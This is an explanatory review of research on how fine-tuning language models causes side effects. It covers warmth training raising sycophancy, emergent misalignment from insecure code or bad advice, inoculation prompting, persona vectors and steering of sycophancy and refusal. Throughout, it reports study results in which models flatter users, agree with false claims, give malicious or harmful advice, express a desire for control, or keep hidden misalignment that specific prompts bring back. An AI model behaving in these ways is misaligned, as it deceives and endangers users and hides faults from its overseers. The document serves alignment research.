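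They then asked the original and warm models questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap grew to 11 points. The increase of about 3.6 points is a better measure of added sycophancy than the 11-point gap, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no belief.

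A cold-tone control helped rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than those of the original models to 3 points higher. The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, but training on rewritten replies evidently doesn't by itself make models less accurate.

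Most other measures hardly changed. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Lost knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Warmth training seems to have changed how the models used what they knew in open-ended answers. The tests measured truthfulness, though, so they can't show how much of the change was dishonesty.

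### False answers and refusals

Training a model not to hallucinate, or state invented facts, can increase or decrease how often it refuses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 30 of them wrong. Training then teaches it to decline when it is unsure, and it judges correctly 90% of the time whether it knows an answer. It now declines 36 of the 40 questions it doesn't know, but also 6 of the 60 it does. Wrong answers fall from 30 to 3, correct answers fall from 70 to 55, and refusals rise from 0 to 42.

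Rewarding a model for answering everything may lead it to answer requests that it should decline. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained without examples of refusal and then rewarded for answering every question. It scored 7% on their misalignment test before any training on bad advice. Its misaligned responses were confined to a few kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

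In OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That average includes seven tests of the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain calculated from the published scores is 0.061. The gain is close to zero on a test of scheming and a test of deception in written reasoning, so refusals may account for much of any overall gain on those two. On medical questions, refusals rose from 0.7% to 8.5%, but the remaining answers also improved by 0.078.

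The comparison could still favour the trained model because it leaves out every prompt that model declined to answer, and those may be the ones it would have handled worst.

Preference training can also improve one property while weakening another. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human preferences made answers seem more helpful but also made them less accurate, because the models learned to put users' satisfaction ahead of the truth. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, general-purpose preference training sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests. A preference dataset combines many kinds of judgement, so a developer who uses one to improve helpfulness may unintentionally train several other properties.

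### Three explanations for the spread

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these side effects, which lead to different predictions about properties that nobody has tested yet. For example, a developer might train a model to give honest health advice without testing how well it protects private information.

| Explanation | Prediction about privacy |
|---|---|
| Training selects a persona | Privacy protection improves in many settings, if the kind of adviser that gives honest health advice is also discreet. |
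| Different tasks share internal representations | It improves most on prompts that the model represents in a similar way to the health questions. |
| The data or the graders overlap | It improves only if the health data also rewarded discretion, or appears to improve because the grader likes the new style. |

### A shared persona

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of author and character during pretraining. According to Wang and colleagues, training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model becomes broadly misaligned.

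Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. If each training example is $L$ times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a helpful one, then after $n$ examples

$$\text{odds of a malicious author} = \text{initial odds} \times L^n.$$

With initial odds of one to a million and $L = 2$, twenty examples make the two authors about equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, a helpful author would supply it too, so $L$ is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This example shows why the same code could have different effects in the original experiment and its educational control, although training doesn't literally calculate these odds.

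Several other results fit the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". They also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on personality questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Training on as few as 36 items shifted several other behaviours towards those seen in people with these traits.

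To test the idea, Nadaf identified a small set of directions inside a model that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. The intervention may therefore have prevented the harmful training from working at all, so the result doesn't show that the persona caused the bad behaviour to spread.

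A single "evil" persona doesn't explain all the evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could behave well on ordinary questions but badly on prompts that resembled its training data. They suggest that models can learn different personas for different contexts.

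Explaining the warmth results also requires a more specific persona, such as a friend who avoids contradicting people. That explanation is plausible, but a suitable persona is easy to think of after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to name the persona first and then predict which properties will change. The forecasts in Hunter and colleagues' trait experiment, described at the start, came close to this, but they were much less accurate than predictions based on other models' results.

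### Overlapping representations

A model may also use the same internal features for different tasks, so that training on one changes its behaviour on the others. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They used models' activations before harmful fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt, then checked how malicious the answers were after training. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training.

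The relation is probably much weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the answers in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the noise, and the correlations appear to be between these averages. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.22 across individual prompts would become about −0.72 in groups of 20. Li and colleagues also reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

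Li and colleagues argue that their results contradict the persona explanation. When they used a system prompt to make models behave maliciously, distance from the training data no longer predicted the answers consistently. This is good evidence that fine-tuning differs from asking a model to play an evil character, but weaker evidence against personas that appear only in certain contexts, because distance could determine where such a persona appears.

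*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence of overlap. Fine-tuning shifted the internal activations for training prompts and test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. OpenAI's health-only result, in which training on medical conversations improved behaviour on coding tasks, is harder to explain by simple similarity. The medical and coding prompts look very different to a person, but nobody has reported how similar their internal activations are in that model.

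### Overlapping data or graders

A side effect could also come from the design of the experiment. A dataset meant to teach one trait may contain examples of another, or a test may reward a style that the model learned in training. The 15 traits in OpenAI's experiment overlap considerably with its tests, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of deception and a test of truthfulness may depend on the same tendency. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence many behaviours. The overlap also makes their experiment weaker evidence about properties unrelated to those traits.

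Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the 53 tests used various grading procedures and rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gains. It is even less likely to explain emergent misalignment, because insecure code contains no praise for dictators and the same graders scored the models trained on secure code. In the warmth experiment, the warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers tended to be slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

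In the privacy example, a developer could compare the explanations by giving the trained model confidential data in a coding task and counting leaks with a program, so that a cautious tone doesn't affect the count. Fewer leaks would fit the persona explanation, provided the health data had not rewarded discretion and the model represents the coding task very differently from health questions. If leaks became rarer only in health conversations, overlapping representations would be the better explanation.

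## Training that changes one property and spares the rest

In the invented factorial experiment, the researcher had a separate dataset for each property. That isn't possible when every training example teaches two traits at once. Suppose a company trains its tax assistant on transcripts from its best adviser, who is always accurate and always flatters the customer. The model will learn both habits, and the company can't fix this by filtering the transcripts, because they all contain flattery.

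### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a simple version of this problem. They took school mathematics questions and rewrote the answers so that every one was in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals even for unrelated requests. To teach it only the capitals, they did the following:

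1. They added a system prompt asking for the unwanted trait, "You always speak in Spanish.", to every training example. The questions and answers stayed the same.
2. They fine-tuned the model as usual.
3. They removed the prompt and tested the model on unrelated requests.

The resulting model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but kept answering in Spanish. This is a double dissociation, even though the two traits always occurred together in the training data.

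Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. In the simplest case, where a model chooses between two continuations, training pushes it towards the right one with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that continuation. If the model gives Spanish a probability of 2%, the push towards Spanish is 0.98. If the prompt raises that probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, so training changes the model very little. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model learns them.

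Two results support this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that brought out an unwanted trait more strongly before training also tended to protect better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" answers in German and "Bob" in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection, and the model answered in German as Bob too.

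The technique also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Broad misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that it fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a larger reduction than with placebo prompts.

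If a model won't follow a prompt, the prompt can't make a trait unsurprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused. Inoculation may therefore be least reliable for traits that earlier safety training suppressed most strongly.

### What inoculation damages and what it hides

The prompt can also weaken the trait the developer wants to keep. GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well with the Spanish prompt than with ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues report no such problem in Qwen, but that result depended on the wording of the test. Qwen answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when told to be concise in a system prompt, and 35% of the time without that instruction.

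In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used malicious answers written in capitals to measure how much inoculation against malice also suppressed the capitals. Inoculation cut a Qwen model's malice score from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100, but also cut its use of capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%. The team had chosen a setting that would preserve at least half of the capitals. A stronger setting removed nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

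This damage may occur partly because the model learns to associate everything in the training data with the prompt. Removing the prompt then suppresses the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that even a fixed, irrelevant prompt could have this effect. Varying the wording of an inoculation prompt helped preserve the wanted trait but often brought back the unwanted one too.

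Grant and colleagues got a different result with irrelevant prompts, which left 95–97% of the malice in place. However, most of the malice that remained after inoculation disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt than in training. So both the meaning of the prompt and the change of context between training and testing matter. An experiment needs an irrelevant prompt as a control to estimate how much each contributes.

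The unwanted trait may also remain in the model and reappear under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" brought out broad misalignment in a model they had inoculated during training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same with prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form but meant the opposite. The problem shrank but remained when the model itself had generated the training answers or when those answers included reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applies inoculation at an earlier stage of training, reports that a related cue raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions.

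Suppressing a trait is also not always enough. If a user gives the wrong greatest common divisor of two numbers, a model that merely stops agreeing doesn't help much, because the user needs the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this kind of question and found that inoculated models rarely made a genuine correction.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose adding a few clean examples, which have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeat these examples under many different prompts and inoculate only the other examples. This gives the model direct evidence that the wanted trait should persist in other contexts. The tax company could use this method only if it obtained a few transcripts without flattery.

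### Supplying the trait's activation

Developers can also supply the unwanted trait inside the model. They first average the model's internal activations over answers that show the trait, then subtract the average over answers that don't. The difference is a direction called a persona vector. During fine-tuning they add it to the activations at one layer,

$$\tilde h = h + \beta v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the persona vector and $\beta$ is the dose. After training they remove it.

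It may seem odd that adding malice during training makes a model less malicious afterwards. Wang, Zou and Wu explain the effect with a one-dimensional approximation. Let $a_0$ be how much of the trait the model has at the start and $a^\dagger$ the amount that best fits the training data. Training balances fitting the data, with weight $w$, against resistance to change, with weight $\rho$. The amount left after the vector is removed is

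$$a^* = \frac{w(a^\dagger-\beta)+\rho a_0}{w+\rho}.$$

Take $a_0=0$, $a^\dagger=10$, $w=3$ and $\rho=1$. Ordinary training leaves the model with 7.5 units of the trait. With a vector dose of 4, the weights have less to supply, and the model keeps only 4.5 units. With a dose of 14, the vector supplies more of the trait than fits the data, so the weights learn to counteract it and the model ends up at −3, below its starting value of 0.

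Grant and colleagues observed this kind of overcorrection when they further trained an already malicious model on malicious answers. Supplying the vector left the model's malice score 61 points lower than training without a defence, while their inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. The vector also reversed the training signal along its own direction, whereas the prompts only moved that signal close to zero. The two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though both work by adding the unwanted trait. However, they did similar damage to the wanted trait. At the dose chosen for comparison, the vector cut capitals to 50.8%.

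Grant and colleagues also tried protecting against one trait with the vector for another:

| Training data | Vector supplied | Dose | Score for the trained trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | none | – | 91.7 |
| Malicious | malice | 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Malicious | sycophancy | 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | none | – | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | sycophancy | 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | malice | 5 | 59.2 |

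A large dose of the malice vector protected against sycophancy almost as well as a small dose of the sycophancy vector. The size of the dose can't fully explain this, because an equally large dose of the sycophancy vector did little against malice. At least in this model, a developer could limit sycophancy without much effect on malice, but not the reverse.

### Removing a concept during training

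The opposite approach is to take the concept away, so that the model can't use it to fit the training data. If $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the developer replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Anything the model learns must then work without that direction. After training, the developer stops removing it.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes a control for this method, using a model that makes predictions from clinical records. During fine-tuning, blocking concepts related to mortality made the model's predictions worse, while blocking the same number of concepts related to artefacts in the data made them better. The difference must therefore come from which concepts were blocked.

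Schreiber and Goldstein report that concept ablation fine-tuning, a version of this method by Casademunt and colleagues, balances learning the task and avoiding misalignment better than stopping training early does. But someone must find the right concepts in each new model.

A model may also represent a trait in more than one way. Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and deleted only the part of the training signal that lay along the malice vector. The model still became almost as malicious as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0, so it evidently had other ways to learn the behaviour. When they instead forced that part of the signal to point away from malice, the score fell to 0.5.

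### Why training finds the broad solution

A model trained on bad medical advice often becomes misaligned much more widely, even though it could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. An invented example shows why the broad solution can be easier to learn. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is $2a+b$ on medical questions and $2a$ on all others, where the settings $a$ and $b$ both start at zero. The training data requires a tendency of 1 on medical questions.

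The narrow solution is $a=0$, $b=1$, which changes the settings by a total distance of 1. Another solution is $a=0.4$, $b=0.2$, which changes them by only about 0.45. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would arrive at the second, because it changes each setting in proportion to its influence on the error. The model's tendency to give bad advice would then be 0.8 on questions unrelated to medicine.

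*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found real models needed smaller weight changes to become broadly misaligned than narrowly misaligned, and that the broad misalignment was more stable. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as the likely route to broad misalignment, since a small shift along one changes behaviour in almost every context.

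In their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. However, as described earlier, Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned most of the insecure coding skill before they became broadly misaligned. If the broad solution were easier at every step, misalignment should have appeared earlier. It may have been growing all along but was too small for the test to detect.

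### Making the broad solution costly

In the example above, adding a few ordinary questions with good answers would change the outcome by requiring $2a=0$, which leaves $a=0$ and $b=1$ as the only solution that fits all the data. Developers can do the same with a real model by mixing ordinary examples into the training data.

They can also add a penalty for departing from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

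where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the predictions of the new model $\theta$ differ from those of the original $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. It matters which prompts the developer uses to calculate it. A penalty calculated on prompts outside the target domain discourages side effects and leaves the model free to learn the task. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the training data, so it also discouraged the behaviour they were trying to teach.

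The experiment compared these methods with inoculation and persona vectors on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Narrow bad advice represented a behaviour that a customer wants to teach the model, so the ideal method would keep it and eliminate broad misalignment. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers, each from a single training run.

| Method | Medical data: broad | Medical data: narrow | Legal data: broad | Legal data: narrow |
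|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 0.2 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| 5% selected ordinary examples | 1.5 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 |

The persona vector and the penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but on the legal data they also blocked most of the narrow behaviour. Only the ordinary examples cleanly separated broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. They left out refusals because refusals made the trained model's answers less coherent.

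The methods also differed on harmless tasks, and a method that is selective in one kind of training can badly impair another. With the penalty, the model easily learned to answer questions in Faroese but couldn't learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings. Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy in mathematics from 66% to 91%, but when a strong "evil" vector was added during training, accuracy fell to 38%.

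The low rates of broad misalignment come from general questions, which can miss the context-specific side effects described earlier. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

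### Less sycophancy with little change in refusal

Most of these experiments separate a narrow behaviour from a broad one, or malice from capital letters. Wang, Zou and Wu applied the activation method to sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests, two of the properties developers most want to tell apart. They used three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

To find a direction for sycophancy, the researchers had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into tens of thousands of separate features. In each model, they chose the feature that was most active in the sycophantic answers relative to the independent ones.

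Next they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, with or without supplying the feature. They removed the feature before testing. At a dose of 5, the 35B model's sycophantic answers fell from 345 to 131 out of 400, and its refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose from 237 to 242 out of 296. These are the 62% fall and 2% rise mentioned at the start. In the 2B model, the same dose lowered sycophancy by 43 percentage points and refusal by 7.

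Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic, but refusal stayed about the same in the two larger ones and fell modestly in the smallest. Three random features per model served as controls. At small doses, none of them changed sycophancy as consistently as the chosen feature, but some raised refusal at least as much. The small gain in refusal is so far only weak evidence that reducing sycophancy increases refusal.

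For the 35B model this is a convincing single dissociation, though it doesn't establish that refusal stayed exactly the same. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 90% interval of about −3.6 to 7.0 points for the change in refusal. Comparing the answers request by request would probably narrow it. Even the top of that interval is small compared with the 53.5-point fall in sycophancy.

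Wang and colleagues then added a sentence or two of pressure to each harmful request, such as an appeal to trust or a warning not to disappoint the user. They used larger doses for this comparison. The figures are percentages of requests refused.

| Model and dose | Request | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, dose 10 | plain | 41.9 | 41.9 | 75.7 |
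| 2B, dose 10 | with pressure | 65.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| 9B, dose 80 | plain | 87.2 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| 9B, dose 80 | with pressure | 90.9 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| 35B, dose 30 | plain | 88.9 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| 35B, dose 30 | with pressure | 91.9 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

In the 35B model, supplying the feature raised refusal under pressure by 41.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning and recovered about 95% of the refusal lost to that fine-tuning. The 9B model recovered more than half of its loss but showed no gain on plain requests. These results fit the idea that sycophancy matters mainly when the user makes refusing feel unkind.

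The 2B model fits this pattern less well. Its refusal of plain requests fell by 7 points at a dose of 5 but rose by 34 points at a dose of 10. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may explain some of this difference. Anyone who saw only the results at the larger dose would have concluded that reducing sycophancy greatly strengthens refusal.

The recovery under pressure also needs stronger controls. The comparison included no random features, and in the 35B model random features could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen one at large doses. Any strong disturbance during training might therefore have preserved some refusal by making the model learn less from the sycophantic answers. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the ordinary examples alone, so it is unclear how much of the original loss came from sycophancy and how much from fine-tuning in general.

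Sycophancy and refusal also overlapped at the start of the experiment. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request used to find the sycophancy feature, and the "sycophantic" answer to them was to comply. They also supplied 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. This overlap should have made the two scores move together, so it strengthens the finding that refusal of plain requests barely changed in the 35B model. But it weakens the result under pressure, because the feature may partly represent compliance with harmful requests. Choosing the feature from the other six kinds of request and dropping those 57 prompts from the test would remove the overlap. The experiment also lacks the reverse result needed for a double dissociation.

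## Changing internal representations one at a time

Wang, Zou and Wu supplied a sycophancy feature to their models during training. Researchers can also alter a trained model's activations while it writes an answer. This takes no further training, so they can try many interventions on the same weights.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers usually find a direction for a property such as sycophancy in the same way as a persona vector, as a difference between two average activations:

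$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-.$$

Here $h^+$ are the activations from $n_+$ answers that show the property, and $h^-$ are those from $n_-$ answers that don't.

Researchers can add or remove the direction $w$ as they do during training. Steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha w$ to an activation $h$, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the property. Projection subtracts $(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$ from $h$, where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $h\cdot\hat w$ is the activation's coordinate along the direction.

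Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for sycophantic answers and (2, −1) for the others. The direction is the difference, (3, 4), and an activation of (4, 2) has a coordinate of 4 along it. Steering with a strength of 0.5 moves the activation to (5.5, 4) and raises the coordinate to 6.5. Projection moves the original activation to (1.6, −1.2), where the coordinate is zero.

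Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to +1 for identical ones. Moving an activation one unit along one direction changes its coordinate along another by the cosine between them. Steering one property would therefore shift the other almost as much if their cosine were 0.99, but only 7% as much if it were 0.07.

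Removing one direction from a model's activations leaves a direction at right angles to it unchanged only at the layer where the researcher intervenes, because later layers can mix the two. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one direction can change how strongly later layers represent another, even when the two are at right angles. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's behaviour as well as the angles between directions.

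### Genuine and sycophantic agreement

A model that accepts a user's false claim may be too inclined to agree. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by sorting answers according to whether the model agreed with the user and whether its answer was correct.

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the user's** | genuine agreement | sycophantic agreement |
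| **Different from the user's** | correct disagreement | incorrect disagreement |

The researchers used nine sets of simple arithmetic and factual questions. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as any alternative and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers.

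The team also added praise to some answers, whether or not the user's claim was correct. The user was introduced as a professor, so calling them brilliant for a claim about a subtraction problem was clearly excessive.

In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2. Four other models showed the same general pattern. In Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, the early-layer directions correctly classified only 58% of sycophantic agreements and misclassified nearly all the rest as genuine. The late-layer directions correctly classified 93%.

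The next step was to steer each behaviour and measure the effect on the other two. The first number in each cell is the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, and the second is the average of the larger side effect.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
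| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

### Ceilings, floors and a harder test

The evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker than these figures suggest. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. Even if it had a single tendency to agree, strengthening that tendency would mainly increase agreement with false claims, since agreement with true claims could hardly rise. Weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones could hardly fall.

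Vennemeyer and colleagues strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement, so a single tendency could have produced both results. The low cosine similarity in the middle layers is evidence against that explanation.

A harder test, based on common misconceptions, largely avoids the problem. It had no knowledge filter. Before steering, the 30B model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. The team used a steering strength of 32 instead of 4.

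| Intervention | Change in sycophantic agreement | Change in genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic direction added | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Sycophantic direction subtracted | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Genuine direction added | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Genuine direction subtracted | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The paper summarises these results as selectivity scores of 4.5 and 2.9. Selectivity is the change in the target divided by the largest side effect, counting any side effect below one point as one point. All the side effects were below one point, so each score equals the change in the target in points. The effects are small, but they form a double dissociation that a ceiling or floor can't easily explain.

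The evidence was mixed in longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions increased the number of times it reversed its position by nearly the same amount, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three behaviours and left out others, such as emotional validation. Their realistic tests do not test praise directly, and their methods can detect only linear representations. The praise measurements are artificial because the model had to complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective.

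### A simpler explanation for the two directions

The model may have no separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. It could instead represent two broader properties of its answer: whether it matches the user's and whether it is false. This explanation is an inference from the experiment's design, not a claim in the paper.

Let $a$ be the shift in activations when the answer matches the user's, and $f$ the shift when the answer is false. If the four kinds of answer are equally common and the shifts simply add, the difference-of-means directions are

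$$w_{\text{sycophantic}} \propto a+f, \qquad w_{\text{genuine}} \propto a-f.$$

If $a$ and $f$ are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is

$$\frac{|a|^2-|f|^2}{|a|^2+|f|^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.99 when $f$ is 7% as large as $a$, and 0.07 when $f$ is 93% as large. The cosine would therefore drop as reported if early layers mainly represented agreement and later layers also represented falsehood.

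This would also explain the steering results. Adding $a+f$ encourages the model both to agree with the user and to say something false. Both effects favour repeating the user's answer when it is wrong, but they roughly cancel when it is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. In each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

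Agreement on matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer, depended on many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness. This fits the assumption about $a$ and $f$. It also means that two properties can have separate directions and still depend on the same components.

Silencing the shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads in that model evidently affected deference much more than knowledge. A similar check on Qwen3-8B is less informative because its accuracy was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing.

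### Side effects on many other properties

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects much more widely. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B using five methods, which differed in how they found a direction and whether they added or removed it. They targeted refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias.

After each intervention, the team checked the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy. They summarised the changes outside the target area as

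$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j^2},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change on dataset $j$. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If one of 16 datasets changed by 40 points and the rest stayed the same, entanglement would be 10 points, although the average change is only 2.5.

Side effects were common and sometimes very large. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and weakening refusal reduced performance on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed little, with average entanglement below 2%.

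Weakening refusal also tended to make models more sycophantic. Wang, Zou and Wu found that reducing sycophancy barely changed their largest model's refusal of plainly worded requests. The effect may be mainly one-way, but the two studies used different models and interventions.

Two methods both reduced invented facts in Llama-3.1-8B, but one also made the model contradict its source documents less often, while the other made it do so more often. Since both methods had the same target, at least some side effects must come from the particular direction and how the researchers applied it.

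Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may pack many concepts into the same limited set of dimensions, so that changing the representation of one disturbs others. Their experiments don't test this.

### Why the results differ

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked only two other behaviours after each intervention, so they would not have noticed if their sycophantic direction also changed a model's politics or moral judgements. Siu and colleagues checked many more properties across up to 75 combinations of model, method and target, and the largest of so many changes is bound to look large. In the most affected areas, average entanglement was about 5% in two of the models and above 10% in Llama.

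The examples used to find the directions also differed. A difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including unintended differences. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied agreement, correctness and praise independently, much as in a factorial experiment. But sets of harmful and harmless requests are likely to differ in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as harm, and steering would then change some of those too.

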